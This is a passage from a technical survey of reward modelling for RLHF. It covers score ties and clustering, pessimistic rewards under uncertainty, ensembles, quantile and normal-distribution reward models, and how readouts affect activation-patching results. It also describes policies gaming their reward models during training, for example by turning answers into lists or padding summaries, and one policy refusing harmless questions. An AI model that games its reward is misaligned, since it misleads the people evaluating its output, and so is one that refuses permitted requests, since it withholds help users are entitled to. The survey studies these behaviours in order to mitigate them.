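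The count of losses favors clustering because it leaves out a large drop on MATH, a set of competition problems. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average there fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. One of the three runs had failed, which made the standard deviation so large (28.3 points) that the drop did not count as significant. Viswanathan and colleagues note that training on raw scores sometimes fails in the same way.

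Much of the benefit of clustering came from limiting the damage done by weak reward models. Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 47.2% of the MATH problems. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, it solved 20.8% after training on raw scores and 45.1% after training on clustered ones, so clustering prevented most of the loss but training still did not help. With Skywork V1, training raised the result to 51.9% on raw scores and 52.6% on clustered ones. All these runs used the same policy model and the same algorithm, which divides by the standard deviation. An algorithm without that step would probably suffer less from oversensitivity.

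### A mean over bins is continuous again

A categorical head bounds the score but does not guarantee that equally good responses tie. Suppose four equally good responses have probabilities of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 for a rating of 3, with the remaining probability on a rating of 2. Their mean ratings are 2.80, 2.81, 2.82 and 2.83. GRPO enlarges these gaps just as it would for a scalar model with the same scores. Training the reward model as a classifier may make its scores more accurate, but it does not by itself remove oversensitivity if the developer decodes by the mean.

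Decoding by the most likely rating would give all four responses a 3, and so an advantage of zero. A response with a probability of 0.49 for the higher rating would get a 2, while one with 0.51 would get a 3. Small errors therefore have no effect on most scores, but near a boundary they can change a score by a full point. Clustering the mean ratings sets the boundaries from the scores in each group instead of fixing them in advance, but the developer has to choose Δ.

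A training loss that gives no credit for ties, such as OPRM's, does not encourage the model to give equally good responses the same rating. The main practical question is therefore whether the pipeline gives the policy tied rewards. A scalar model with clustering does this, unlike a categorical model with mean decoding.

### When ties slow learning

Reducing the differences between scores has a cost, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse mathematically. In a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response y, the gradient of the average reward with respect to that logit is

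π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

If all the likely responses score close to the average, the gradient almost vanishes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores across the starting policy's responses. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

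They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Five of the reward models were ordinary Bradley-Terry models, and the researchers made a sixth from the true reward by shrinking the gaps between responses' scores while keeping their order. The sixth model was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others on a common scale. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. Across the six models, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward after one pass through the data was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on the policy's own responses and the same gain was −0.28, partly because the researchers had deliberately included an accurate model with low variance.

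Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Reward differences between good and bad responses help the policy learn, whereas differences among equally good ones mislead it. The two sets of experiments also cover different stages of training. Razin and colleagues measured progress early in training, when most of the policy's responses can still improve. They found that with longer training against an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Ties helped at this later stage in the hedging experiment.

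The choice of algorithm also changes the balance. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score but does not divide by the standard deviation. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its advantages run from −2 to 2. For 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, they run from −0.02 to 0.02, so the policy barely changes. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are equally large in both cases. This avoids slow learning if the small gaps reflect real differences between responses, but amplifies errors if they do not. Razin and colleagues expect multiplying all rewards by a constant to cause the same problem, because it increases the noise in the gradient along with the signal. In their preliminary experiments, this rescaling did not change the trends.

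Ties are most likely to hurt training on hard prompts. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong but one is closer to a solution, the raw score may be higher for that one, while clustering may put all eight on the same level and leave the policy with no training signal. How often this happens depends on the policy, since Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can give widely separated scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. With Δ = 10, a policy whose responses to most prompts score within a few points of each other would get almost no training signal from Skywork V1. A developer who changes the policy model should check how many groups are entirely tied before reusing the old threshold.

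## Lowering the reward where the model is in doubt

Bounds and ties limit the harm from wrong scores without identifying which scores are wrong. Pessimism is more selective because it lowers a response's reward more when the reward model is less sure about it. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give a minimal example in which one response scores slightly higher than another, but its score is much less certain. They argue that the lower-scoring response is the more reasonable choice.

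Doubt should count against a response even if the reward model overestimates as often as it underestimates, because a policy optimized for high scores favors overestimated responses, mostly from where the errors are large. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error with standard deviation s, both normally distributed. Responses that score 3 then have an average quality of 3/(1 + s²), which is 2.4 for s = 0.5 and only 0.6 for s = 2. A reward model that already output 2.4 and 0.6 instead of 3 would need no further correction. Lowering its scores further would make sense only for a developer who minds a bad response more than they value one that is good by the same amount.

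### A pessimistic reward from a distribution

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how far to lower the score. Their paper is purely theoretical and contains no experiments. They imagine an adversary who replaces the predicted distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays for the change at a price of β per unit of KL divergence. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

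pessimistic reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

With bins at scores z_i, the minimum takes a few lines to find. Define

C = Σ_i p_i exp(−z_i/β) and Q*_i = p_i exp(−z_i/β) / C,

so Q* is the predicted distribution tilted towards low scores. Solving the second equation for p_i and substituting it into the KL term turns the adversary's total into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

The first term is never negative and vanishes only when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

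−β log C = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For a categorical head this is a finite sum with one term per bin, so the developer can compute it exactly.

Three simpler rules follow from the formula. For large β it can be expanded as

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. As β grows, only the mean remains. If the distribution is normal, the terms after the variance are all zero and "mean minus variance/(2β)" is exact. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst case, and the formula gives the lowest score that p allows.

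Suppose response A is certain to score 4, while response B scores 5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. B has a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 2.56.

| β | Exact reward for B | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Adversary's probability for a score of 1 | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.06 | 4.07 | 27% | B |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 93% | A |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −8.6 | over 99% | A |

B wins only if β is above about 7. At β = 0.1, the variance formula gives B a reward far below 1, the lowest score B can receive. The exact formula can't do this, because its result always lies between the lowest possible score and the mean.

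The exact formula is easy to compute from bins, but it has its own weakness. At small β it depends on the smallest probabilities in the distribution, so it is only as reliable as the model's estimates of rare bad scores. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 5 with probability 0.999 and 1 with probability 0.001 gets only 1.69. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so as β approaches 0, all responses scored by a categorical head tie at the score of the lowest bin. Smoothed targets such as HL-Gauss put still more probability in bins where no label fell.

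The adjustment can also raise the reward of uncertain responses. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation, which treats the policy as a posterior distribution, leads to β log E[exp(r/β)], which gives B a reward of 4.78 at β = 1. The same expression appeared earlier as the optimal value of a partial response in *Q♯*. Optimism is justified there because the policy can steer towards good continuations, but it can't control whether the score of a finished response is right.

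### Ensembles of scalar models

A developer can also get a distribution from several scalar models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. If the five scores are treated as equally likely, the mean and the minimum are the two limits of the pessimistic formula, and the mean minus λ times the variance is an approximation to it.

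The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels reversed to imitate disagreement between annotators. The members of each ensemble shared a pretrained network and training data, and differed only in the random seed for the new scalar head and the order of the data.

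In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single model's, and up to about 75% higher with reversed labels. With reversed labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimization, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty prevented it. In PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy's final gold score was much lower.

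The disagreement between ensemble members changed as the theory of selection predicts. With reversed labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold while PPO optimized the mean score, as the policy moved towards responses that some member overrated. A variance penalty of λ = 0.1 limited the growth to about 20%.

That λ is far smaller than the theoretical value. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the policy's KL coefficient, which gives λ = 1/(2β), or 50 for a coefficient of 0.01. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal, and suspect that a freely chosen λ makes up for badly calibrated variances. A variance estimated from five models is also very imprecise, with a relative error of about 71% even for normally distributed scores. Multiplying such an estimate by 50 would add a lot of noise to the reward.

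#### Errors that all members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

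The 25 reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences, but their scores differed on the responses that optimization favours. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% for an average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for an ensemble with separate pretraining. These figures are for the largest model size, and the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

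The choice of combining rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, the minimum did worse overall, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on summarization. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from averaging away individual errors, which doesn't require a pessimistic rule. The minimum and the median also require the centred scores described earlier, because otherwise one member's lower zero point could determine the result.

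Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did not prevent reward hacking in PPO. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. In every case, the individual ensemble members gave higher scores to the same change.

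A simple model shows why no combining rule can fix this. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part common to all members, with variance a, and an independent part, with variance b. Averaging K members leaves an error variance of a + b/K, so a never shrinks. The spread between members estimates only b, so a penalty on it does not reflect the common part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members share a bias, the policy obtained from a growing ensemble converges to the one that is optimal for the biased average reward. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses but too little far from the training data, where they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

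Barla and colleagues apply the worst-case rule without a reward model. They train several policies directly on separate parts of the preference data, correct for each policy's scale, and give each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it. For finite sets of prompts and responses, they prove that the resulting policy performs comparably to any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data barely cover other responses. The method improved on ordinary direct preference optimization for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. It still depends on disagreement between the policies, so it does not penalize a preference that all of them learn from the data.

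### Quantile reward models

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, obtained a distribution from one network trained on ratings. The ratings covered 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, on a common scale from 0 to 1. On top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model, he fitted 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 5% to 95%. A small gating network then reads the prompt and weights the attributes:

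Q(τ) = Σ_m g_m Q_m(τ),

where Q_m(τ) is the τ-quantile of attribute m and the weights g_m add up to one.

Averaging quantiles does not generally produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose two attributes have equal weights, and a response is certain to score 0 on one and 1 on the other. A mixture would put half the probability on each score, while the averaged quantiles all equal 0.5. Conflict between attributes, such as when a helpful answer is also harmful, therefore does not widen the spread of the averaged quantiles. That spread reflects only how much the ratings vary within each attribute.

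The model scored 91.2% on RewardBench. ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts a single number per attribute, scored 90.8%, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the frozen network scored 83.6%. Most of the improvement over Bradley-Terry therefore comes from the attribute ratings and the gating, and at most 0.4 points come from the quantiles.

For risk-averse training, Dorka replaced the mean score with the average of −exp(−λr) over the quantiles. This ranks responses exactly as the pessimistic formula does with β = 1/λ, because the logarithm preserves order, but the gaps between rewards differ. With λ = 1, raising a score with no spread across its quantiles from 1 to 2 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

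He trained two 8-billion-parameter policies on the same prompts with RLOO, one on the mean and one on the risk-averse reward. The risk-averse policy ended with higher predicted quantiles between 5% and 25% and about the same predicted mean, so training can raise the lower tail of the predicted distribution without lowering its mean much. The experiment doesn't test for reward hacking, because the same reward model both trained the policies and provided the only evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit errors in the lower quantiles would have produced the same result.

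### A normal distribution learned from comparisons

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested their policies with an outside judge. Their reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and learns both from preference pairs. The probability that the first response wins is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the two normal distributions:

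P = E[logistic(z)], with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

Comparisons also give little information about σ here. A difference in means of 1 with no spread gives P = 0.73, and so does a difference of 2 with a combined standard deviation of about 2.8. If the means are equal, P is one half for every σ, so an even split among annotators is no reason to widen either distribution.

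Sun and colleagues do not use σ directly as the measure of doubt. They measure how much the response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses from the same training run:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The average overlap u lies between 0 and 1, and the policy's reward is μ − λu, with λ = 10.

#### Results with the same policy training

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO against this model and six alternatives, including ensembles of five Bradley-Terry models. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The table gives the highest win rate during training and the step where it occurred.

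| Reward | Highest win rate (%) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 14.6 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1 | 640 |
| Ensemble, mean | 47.0 | 896 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 50.3 | 896 |
| Ensemble, mean minus 0.5 × variance | 47.8 | 896 |
| Normal distribution with overlap penalty | 54.7 | 960 |

The other two alternatives, a reward model with several heads and one trained on augmented data, reached peak win rates of 40.7% and 49.2%. The ensembles delayed the decline without raising the peak much, while the overlap penalty delayed the decline and raised the peak. The policy trained with the Bradley-Terry reward model also refused some harmless questions that the policy trained with the overlap penalty answered. The comparison somewhat favours the overlap penalty, because Sun and colleagues tried several values of λ for it but took the ensembles' variance weight from earlier work.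 The win rates also have no error bars.

With no penalty, the new model did about as well as Bradley-Terry, so the gain comes from the penalty. Penalizing σ itself worked less well. This matters for the interpretation, because overlap and spread can move in opposite directions. Suppose the other responses all have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty on a new response is then:

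| Mean of the new response | Penalty if its standard deviation is 1 | Penalty if its standard deviation is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| 4 points higher | 1.4 | 5.4 |

A wide distribution increases the penalty only for a response whose mean stands out. A response with a high mean and a narrow distribution receives almost no penalty, so its lead over a typical response grows from 4 points to 12.6. If that high mean is wrong, the penalty makes the error worse. Part of the gain in win rate may therefore come from the changed spacing of the rewards rather than from better detection of errors.

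Sun and colleagues also tested whether u detects noisy labels and unfamiliar data. As they reversed more of the training labels, u rose, peaked when half were reversed, and then fell. The ensemble's standard deviation showed no such pattern. But when half the labels are reversed, no response wins consistently, so the predicted means move closer together and the overlap rises even if σ stays the same. A Bradley-Terry model with an arbitrary fixed spread should therefore show a similar peak in u. On mathematical, legal and foreign-language data, u was higher than on ordinary chat. This result is more encouraging, but u would also be higher on any data set whose responses get similar scores.

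### Disagreement is not doubt

A penalty on spread is based on the assumption that responses with wide distributions are likely to have wrong scores. For a model trained on ratings, the spread mostly reflects disagreement between people, which Dorka says is the kind of uncertainty he models. Hahami and colleagues' formula instead requires well-calibrated epistemic uncertainty.

In the earlier example, the 20% chance that response B scores 1 might mean that one person in five dislikes it. The reward model would then have made no error, and preferring A would protect the minority but accept a lower average score. That can be right for harmful content, as in the jailbreak experiment with distributional preference learning, and wrong for a joke or a political opinion. If the 20% instead reflects doubt about whether B contains a factual error that everyone would mind, caution makes sense because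 B might be worse for everyone. The formula gives B the same reward in both cases.

An ensemble of categorical heads could separate disagreement among raters from the model's own doubt, using the split of the total variance described earlier. The developer would take the mean of each head and then apply the pessimistic formula across those means. If two heads both predict an even split between ratings of 1 and 5, the reward stays at 3. If one head predicts only 1s and the other only 5s, the formula gives 1.67 at β = 1. Applying the formula to the pooled distribution instead would give 1.67 in both cases, which would lower the first response's reward only because raters disagree about it. None of the policy-training experiments above combined an ensemble with categorical heads in this way, and the method would still miss errors that all the heads share.

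### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure directly how unusual a response is, without using a predicted distribution. They train a small network to reproduce a scalar reward model's hidden features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network's error is low on similar responses and higher on unusual ones, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

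They tested the method on best-of-n selection with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The small network was trained only on responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy of the answers selected from 512 candidates per problem on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks.

| Selection by | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
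| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates, so the penalty prevented most of the decline. But ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary response worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks, so the reward model was evidently very weak there. The experiment shows that the reward model is more likely to err on unusual responses, but not how much the penalty would help a strong reward model. The standard version of this technique in exploration research, which reproduces the features of a random network, helped much less.

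This penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators or between models, so it could catch some of the errors that ensembles share. It would probably miss others, such as the overuse of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Half of the answers were lists, but a single answer in list format is not unusual.

### Other methods from 2026

No study seems to have compared categorical, normal and ensemble uncertainty under the same policy training yet. Sun and colleagues come closest, but they don't include a categorical head. *RewardUQ* covers neither categorical heads nor policy training.

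Two other studies from 2026 change the advantage instead of the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by Pan, Yang and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a group of four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8 and a long, repetitive one 20, which pulls the group's mean up to 9. GRPO then gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66.

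Pan and colleagues use a reward model that predicts quantiles, and take the median as the score. On held-out rated responses, they find how many neighbouring quantile intervals they must join to cover a chosen share of the ratings, say 90%. They then join the same number of intervals for a new response and use the combined width to measure its uncertainty. GRPO gives less weight to responses with wide intervals, so the policy learns less from them in either direction, whereas subtracting a penalty would push the policy away from them. On three preference data sets, they report better calibration and less reward hacking than with standard GRPO.

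The coverage guarantee holds only if new responces come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and policy training breaks this condition. The correction also uses the same number of intervals for every response. It can widen intervals that are too narrow in general, but it can't detect that they are too narrow for a kind of response the policy has just started producing. And because the intervals have to cover individual ratings, they are wide wherever people disagree.

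*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an ordinary scalar head with weights w. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of response j is w·(h_j − h̄), where h_j is its hidden state and h̄ the group's average. The smallest change in w that could reverse the sign of this advantage A_j has length

|A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

If the hidden state lies 10 units from the average, a change of 0.1 in the last layer's weights is enough to reverse an advantage of 1. At a distance of 2, it takes a change of 0.5. The constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves free for each prompt cancels out, so the method avoids the zero-point problem of ensembles. However, it covers only errors in the last layer. If the hidden state itself represents a padded answer as a good one, the advantage can be wrong even when it would take a large change in the weights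 to reverse it.

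## Reading the effect of an intervention from the score

Researchers can test what a reward model responds to by comparing its scores before and after a change. They can edit the response, for example by making it longer, or change the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses both methods on language models that rate answers. It reveals a bias through edits such as adding an academic-looking citation, and steers the activations along the direction where the bias concentrates to try to control it.

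The interpretation of a change in score after an intervention depends on the reward model's head and decoding. The same intervention on the network can raise a categorical model's mean rating by almost a full point on one response and by less than 0.05 points on another.

### A scalar score splits into contributions

In a transformer, the final hidden state h is a running total. It starts as the embedding of the last token, and every attention layer and every MLP (a small feed-forward network) adds its output. With u_k for the k-th of these terms, a scalar head gives

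r = w·h + b = b + Σ_k w·u_k,

so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. An intervention that changes the final hidden state by δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the score was before. If δ is at right angles to w, the score stays the same.

Many current models divide h by its root-mean-square size just before the head. The split is still exact for a given response if the analyst treats that size as a constant, but a component can also affect the score by changing the size. For example, a component that doubles the size of h without adding anything along w has a contribution of zero but halves the contribution of every other component.

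For a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scores are in log-odds of preference. If an edit raises a response's score by 1, the predicted odds that an annotator prefers it to any fixed alternative rise by a factor of about 2.7, whether they started at 1 to 1 or at 50 to 1. The loss allows an arbitrary constant to be added to all scores for a given prompt. This constant cancels when both versions of the response answer the same prompt, but not when the researcher edits the prompt, which makes the change in score hard to interpret. A scalar head trained on ratings gives scores in the units of the rating scale.

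### Why a confident prediction hides an effect

A categorical head has a weight vector w_j and a constant b_j for each bin, and the logits ℓ_j = w_j·h + b_j split into contributions just as a scalar score does. The decoded mean V = Σ_i p_i z_i does not, because the softmax comes in between. The derivative of p_i with respect to ℓ_j is p_i(1 − p_i) if i = j and −p_i p_j otherwise. Multiplying by the bin values z_i and adding up gives

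∂V/∂ℓ_j = p_j (z_j − V).

By the chain rule, the gradient at the hidden state is then

∇V = Σ_j p_j (z_j − V) w_j = Σ_j p_j (z_j − V)(w_j − w̄), with w̄ = Σ_j p_j w_j.

Subtracting w̄ changes nothing, because the factors p_j(z_j − V) add up to zero. The result is the covariance between the bins' values and their weight vectors under the predicted distribution. Unlike the gradient used in training, it does not depend on any label.

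A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. For a small change δ in the hidden state, therefore,

|change in V| ≤ (standard deviation of z_j) · (standard deviation of w_j·δ).

The first factor is the spread of the predicted ratings. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one bin, both factors are close to zero and the mean hardly moves.

Suppose a response can get only a 1 or a 5, and an intervention raises the log-odds of a 5 by one unit. If the two scores start out equally likely, the probability of a 5 rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and the mean score rises from 3 to 3.92. If the log-odds start at 4, the probability rises from 0.982 to 0.993 and the mean rises by only 0.045. The intervention is equally strong in both cases, but it raises the mean about 20 times as much in the first.

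A score can also flatten without bins. The bounded scalar head of Qi and colleagues rises by 0.25 when its raw output goes from 0 to 1, but by only 0.015 when it goes from 4 to 5. Any score with a ceiling must flatten near it, so the relevant contrast is between bounded and unbounded scores.

Wang and colleagues found that a written explanation narrows the distribution of a language-model judge's ratings. By the bound above, a change to the judge's activations at the rating step should therefore also move its mean rating less after an explanation.

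The same intervention can also raise the scores of some responses and lower those of others. Suppose it raises only the logit for a score of 3, by one unit. A response with its probability split evenly between 1 and 3 goes from a mean of 2 to 2.46, while one with its probability split evenly between 3 and 5 drops from 4 to 3.54. The average effect over the two responses is zero. With a scalar head, adding the same δ to every final hidden state moves all scores in the same direction.

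If the mean is the reward, the policy gains exactly 0.045, at least before GRPO's standardization. This small change in the mean is misleading only as a measure of how strongly the network responded.

### Effects that cancel or disappear in rounding

An intervention can also change the distribution a lot without moving the mean. Adding a divisive joke might do this. Suppose a response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 for the ratings 1 to 5. If the intervention multiplies the odds of a 1 against a 3, and of a 5 against a 3, by six, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3. The mean stays at 3, but the standard deviation grows from 1.0 to 1.6.

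A rounded score loses different information, because it changes only when the unrounded score crosses a threshold. An edit that raises the unrounded score from 2.6 to 3.4 leaves the rounded score at 3, while one that raises it from 3.4 to 3.6 seems to add a full point.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this is a particular problem when several components each contribute part of an effect. Suppose three components each add 0.3 to a score that starts at 2.0. Restoring any one gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, so none seems to matter. If the score starts at 2.3, restoring any one gives 2.6, which rounds to 3, so each seems to produce the whole effect.

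Averaging over many prompts can recover an effect that rounding hides. If an edit adds 0.2 to every score and the scores are spread evenly between thresholds one point apart, 20% of them cross a threshold and the average rounded score rises by 0.2. With 400 prompts, the standard error of that rise is about 0.02. But if all the scores start between 2.6 and 3.2, none crosses 3.5, and adding more prompts won't reveal the effect. With reward clustering, the thresholds also depend on the other responses in the group, so editing one response can change the rewards of unedited ones.

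### Choosing a readout

The table compares four readouts on the examples with ratings from 1 to 5. The distance is how far probability moves along the scale on average. The KL divergence is measured from the old distribution to the new one.

| Change | Mean | Rounded mean | Log-odds of 5 against 1 | Distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of log-odds from an even split | +0.92 | +1 | +1 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
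| One unit of log-odds from 4 | +0.045 | 0 | +1 | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| Probability moves to both ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

Only the log-odds give the first two interventions the same size, and only the two distance measures register the third. Distances are never negative, so they can't distinguish an improvement from damage, and random disturbances add up instead of cancelling. A researcher who uses them therefore needs to compare the intervention with random changes of the same size.

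When there are more than two ratings, the log-odds of a rating of k or higher take all of them into account, unlike the log-odds of one rating against another. The gradient is the average weight vector for ratings of k and above, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the same average for ratings below k. This difference need not shrink as the model becomes confident, so these log-odds can still show an effect when the mean rating has stopped changing.

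Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice matters in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks how far the second run's output moves towards the first's. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found two attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

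Zhang and Nanda detected only one of these heads when they measured the probability of the correct name. That probability was only 0.03 on the altered sentences, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The other head lowered it by 0.022, just short of their detection threshold. They detected both heads when they measured the difference between the two names' logits instead. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect neither head from it. A mean rating likewise cannot fall below the lowest rating, so components that lower the score will be hard to find on responses already close to that minimum.

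The readout also affected how much a token's position seemed to matter. In a test of factual recall, the effects at the last token of the subject were 4.3 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times as large when measured by logit difference.

Both pairs of researchers, each of which includes Nanda, prefer the logit difference for finding important components. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can appear to help if the model was confidently wrong, because the damage makes it less confident. Mean ratings have a similar problem. If damage makes all five ratings equally likely, every response gets a mean rating of 3, which raises the score of a bad response and lowers the score of a good one.

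In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) patched two language models that rate summaries from 1 to 5, comparing clean summaries with copies that contained one error, such as a swapped name. They measured the effect of a patch by the logit difference in some tests and by the mean rating in others. They expressed each effect as a share of the total difference between the clean summary and the faulty copy, so 1 means that a patch fully restores the clean rating.

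Components' shares of a change in mean rating may not add up to 100%, even when their shares of the change in log-odds do. Suppose the only possible ratings are 1 and 5, the log-odds of a 5 are 4 for the clean copy and −4 for the faulty one, and four components each restore two units. Each component's share is 25% in log-odds but only 10.5% in mean rating, so the four shares of the mean rating add up to 42%. The shares are smaller because restoring any one component alone moves the log-odds from −4 to −2, a range in which the mean rating changes little. Effects from the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

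Vasava and Jiang also left out pairs whose mean rating barely changed, since dividing by a tiny difference gives unstable shares. They acknowledge that this excludes errors the judges missed. It may also exclude errors that had a strong effect inside the network but occurred where the mean rating was insensitive. Checking the log-odds of the excluded pairs would distinguish these two kinds of error.

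### The missing comparison

No study seems to have applied the same intervention to a scalar and a categorical head trained on the same network and data, so the contrast between the two heads is based on their formulas, not on measurements. One could test it directly, with little compute, by fitting both heads to the same ratings on one frozen network, making identical changes to the hidden state, and comparing the outputs.

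The closest existing work, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), compares two answer formats within each of five language models. Each model judged the same material on a scale from 1 to 5 and with labels such as yes and no, and the two answers can disagree. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

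Feldhus and colleagues argue that a shared set of components computes the judgement and that later components convert it into the requested format. To test this, they copied the shared components' activations from a prompt with a top rating into a prompt that would normally get a negative label. With Qwen2.5-7B, the label became positive in at least 99% of pairs on three of the tasks. With Gemma-3-27B, the label became positive in 97% of pairs on one task, but in about 5% or fewer on the other four. They attribute the failures mainly to the later components that convert the judgement.

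The share of changed labels, though, counts only cases where the probability crosses the decision threshold. On those three tasks, Qwen's average probability for the positive label rose from at most 17% to at least 85%. If we treat these averages as single cases, that is a shift of at least 3.3 in log-odds. The same shift starting from 1% would reach only 22%, so the label would stay negative. Low rates for other models could therefore reflect more confident initial predictions as well as a weaker effect.

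Feldhus and colleagues also copied activations in the other direction, from the label format into the rating format. For most combinations of model and task, the mean rating rose on a majority of pairs but the most likely rating rarely changed. Whether there is an effect to report therefore depends on whether one decodes the mean or the most likely rating from the same predicted distribution.

Feldhus and colleagues also use the mean rating to search for important components, multiplying its gradient by the difference in activations. This linear estimate can be badly wrong for a confident prediction. In the example with ratings 1 and 5, lowering the log-odds from 4 to 0 reduces the mean by 1.93, but the estimate based on the gradient at the starting point is a drop of 0.28. Actual patching does not have this problem. When they checked their results by patching, restoring at most 200 connections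 recovered nearly all of the difference in mean rating in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task.

### Contributions and causes in scalar reward models

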